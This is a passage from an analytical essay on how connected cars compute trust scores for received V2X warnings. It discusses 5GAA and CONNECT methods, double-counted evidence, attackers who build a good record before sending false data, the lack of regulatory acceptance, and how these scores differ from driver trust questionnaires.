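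The clearest published result comes from cruise control. In *Vehicle-to-Everything Trust*, Trkulja, Hermann and colleagues (2025) connected the prototype to a traffic simulation and attacked it with three kinds of false data. Combining several security mechanisms led to 86 per cent fewer crashes than using a single mechanism, such as a plausibility check.

This is good evidence that combining sources helps against those attacks. It is weaker evidence for the trust calculation itself, because a simpler rule, such as rejecting data whenever any mechanism raises an alarm, might also have prevented many of the crashes. A crash count also doesn't measure how often the cars rejected genuine data. In cruise control, that mistake may only lengthen the gap to the car in front, but in emergency braking it could cause a collision.

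CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's final public summary, describes a working framework but gives no comparable figures for the other two demonstrations.

### Who sets the required level?

The manufacturer sets the required level while designing the car, and its choices can matter as much as the evidence. In the example above, lowering the baseline from 0.2 to 0 would reduce the required belief from 0.52 to 0.4. A message with a belief of 0.45 could then make one company's car brake but not another's.

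The harm ratings depend just as much on judgement. For the warning messages themselves, 5GAA's example allows disbelief of up to 0.70 because it rates the safety impact of fake locations as negligible. The risk analysis in the same white paper rates their overall impact as "major", which would lower the limit to 0.25 under 5GAA's conversion table. The 0.70 limit has no effect, because a message that meets the belief requirement of 0.4 cannot have more than 0.6 disbelief.

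Supporters can reply that every design contains such judgements, and that with this method they are at least written down where an assessor can challenge them. 5GAA also wants standards bodies to agree on how to set baselines and weights. That would make cars from different companies more consistent, but a car with a strict required trust level may still ignore a true warning, which can also be fatal.

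If the car can only brake or not brake, it should brake when the expected probability that the warning is true is above F / (F + M), where F is the harm of braking for a false warning and M is the harm of missing a true one. A required level of 0.8 is therefore right only if braking for a false warning is four times as harmful as missing a true one. If the ratio is reversed, the right level is 0.2. The car's own sensors reduce M because they may still detect the danger in time, but they help least when a lorry blocks their view. 5GAA's formula for required belief has no term for M, which seems to be its most serious weakness for emergency braking.

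### The same evidence, counted twice

Suppose one vehicle reports an obstacle and three others repeat its message. If the receiving car counts these as four independent observations, the expected probability is 0.833 and the warning passes a required level of 0.8. If it correctly counts them as one, the expected probability is 0.667 and the warning fails. The repeated messages raise confidence without adding information, much as 12 similar camera frames do in Pai's calculation for aircraft braking.

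Security evidence can overlap in the same way. In the example from Hermann and colleagues, MACsec and TLS, which both protect messages in transit, each reduce the same interception risk from 4 points to 1. They assess each protection separately, and the five reductions in their table add up to 27 points, although only 18 points of risk exist. They scale the weights to add up to 1, but two protections against the same attack still both raise the score.

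Subjective logic offers different rules for combining opinions from independent and dependent sources. Cumulative fusion treats sources as independent, so each one makes the result more certain. Averaging fusion suits dependent sources because repeating the same opinion does not make the result more certain. The designer still has to know which sources depend on each other, and the receiving car may be unable to tell where a relayed message originated.

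5GAA mixes up the two rules in its table of results. The two cases that pass match cumulative fusion, while the two that fail match a simple average. Using either rule throughout would not change those four verdicts, but it would change the scores. With one of three checks passed, for instance, belief would be 0.55 under cumulative fusion instead of 0.43.

### Attackers who build a good record first

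An attacker can send accurate reports for weeks and then send a false one at a critical moment. Suppose a vehicle has sent 98 confirmed reports and no false ones, which gives it a score of 0.99. If it then starts sending false warnings, and the receiving car detects each one only after accepting it, the car will accept 24 of them before the score falls below 0.8.

One response is to penalize lies more heavily than the basic formulas do. *Trust-Aware Resilient Control and Coordination of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2023) uses a model in which a single bad action can greatly reduce trust, which is then hard to regain. If each lie counted as 50 observations, the first would reduce the attacker's score to 0.66, and the attacker would need 105 accurate reports to return to 0.8. But an honest vehicle with one brief sensor fault would receive the same penalty, and the receiving car would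 still have acted on the first lie.

A sender's good record should be only part of the evidence for trusting its data. CONNECT also checks the sender's software and the plausibility of the current message, and a long record of accurate messages does not help a vehicle pass those checks. The receiving car can brake gently at first, then harder once its own sensors confirm the danger. The first false message can still do harm, but these measures limit what an attacker gains from weeks of good behaviour.

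Tests without a realistic attacker can't show whether a trust model works as a defence. *A Survey of Security Threats and Trust Management* criticises one model for being tested this way. In that model, a car trusts a sender whose report agrees with those of neighbouring cars, so several attackers could presumably gain its trust by sending matching reports.

### Scores without accident data

Nobody has shown that about 82 per cent of messages with an expected probability of 0.818 are true, so the score cannot be read as a measured failure rate. The available tests use simulations or small experiments, and no one has compared the scores with accident records. 5GAA considers the method thoroughly validated for security but calls its application to safety "experimental". Newer work has not filled this gap. *Trust as a Field* (2026), for example, extends trust scores from single vehicles to whole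 stretches of road but tests its method on synthetic vehicle movements.

Researchers can reply that accidents are too rare to be the main test, and that a car can check many messages soon after receiving them. When the lorry changes lane, the car's cameras can show whether the vehicle ahead stopped. Comparing many such results with the scores would test the scores the same way as the landing aid's confidence figure. *A Subjective-Logic-based Reliability Estimation Mechanism for Cooperative Information* (2019) reports good results from a real-world experiment in which a vehicle applied four tests to data from a roadside unit, so such evidence can be collected.

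Such a check would show whether the scores were accurate in ordinary traffic. It would be less informative about attacks, because attackers adapt to whatever the system accepts. Researchers would also need crash data to show that acting on the scores reduces injuries, just as regulators need it before relying on near misses as safety indicators.

### No official acceptance yet

As of early December 2026, no regulator or published standard appears to have accepted a calculated trust score as safety evidence. Some standards cover parts of the process. Carmakers already use ISO/SAE 21434 to analyse security risks and ISO 26262 to analyse hazards from faults, and 5GAA takes its risk levels from both. ETSI, a European telecoms standards body, has specified how vehicles report suspicious messages to a central authority. None of these specifies the trust level required for automatic braking.

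In preparation for standards, ETSI has also been studying the safety problems of letting received messages trigger a driving action, and it planned a stable draft for January 2026. 3GPP, which writes mobile network standards, has treated dynamic trust evaluation as outside its scope. CCAM, the European partnership for connected and automated driving, reports that CONNECT is exploring endorsement by the open-source Eclipse community. Endorsement could help developers adopt the software, but it would not oblige a regulator to accept the trust scores.

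5GAA's *Safety Treatment in V2X Applications Phase 2* (2025) follows conventional safety engineering in saying that, if a failure could cause severe danger, the probability of remaining errors must stay below a reasonably small value. A score of 0.818 leaves an 18 per cent chance that the statement is false, which is far too high for a system that acts on that statement alone. A car could more plausibly use trust scores to weight messages alongside its own sensor data, with the safety case resting on tests of the whole system. An approval authority could then assess how often the car brakes wrongly or fails to brake, as it would for any other design.

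### Trust scores and questionnaires

Psychologists usually measure people's trust in automated driving with questionnaires. A participant drives or rides in the car, then rates statements such as "I can rely on this system" from 1 to 7. The average rating measures the person's attitude, which depends partly on how many different situations they have experienced and whether they have seen the system fail and recover.

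CONNECT's score is a machine's estimate of how trustworthy one piece of data is at one moment. The driver may never know that the estimate exists, and can trust the car completely even when the car rejects a message from an unknown sender.

Questionnaire scores and calculated trust scores also need different tests. Researchers can check a questionnaire against behaviour, such as how often drivers watch the road or take over, and against the same person's answers on another day. Many questionnaires have weak evidence of this kind. A trust score for received data has to match how often the data turns out to be true, which drivers' opinions cannot show.

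Subtracting the car's trust score from the driver's rating would therefore not be a valid way to detect over-trust. A driver who gives an average rating of 6 out of 7 would score 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the 0.818 in the worked example. This match would be meaningless because the driver was rating a whole car and the car was rating another vehicle's warnings. A fair comparison would require asking the driver how likely this particular warning is to be true, then checking both the driver's answer and the car's score against what happened on the road.
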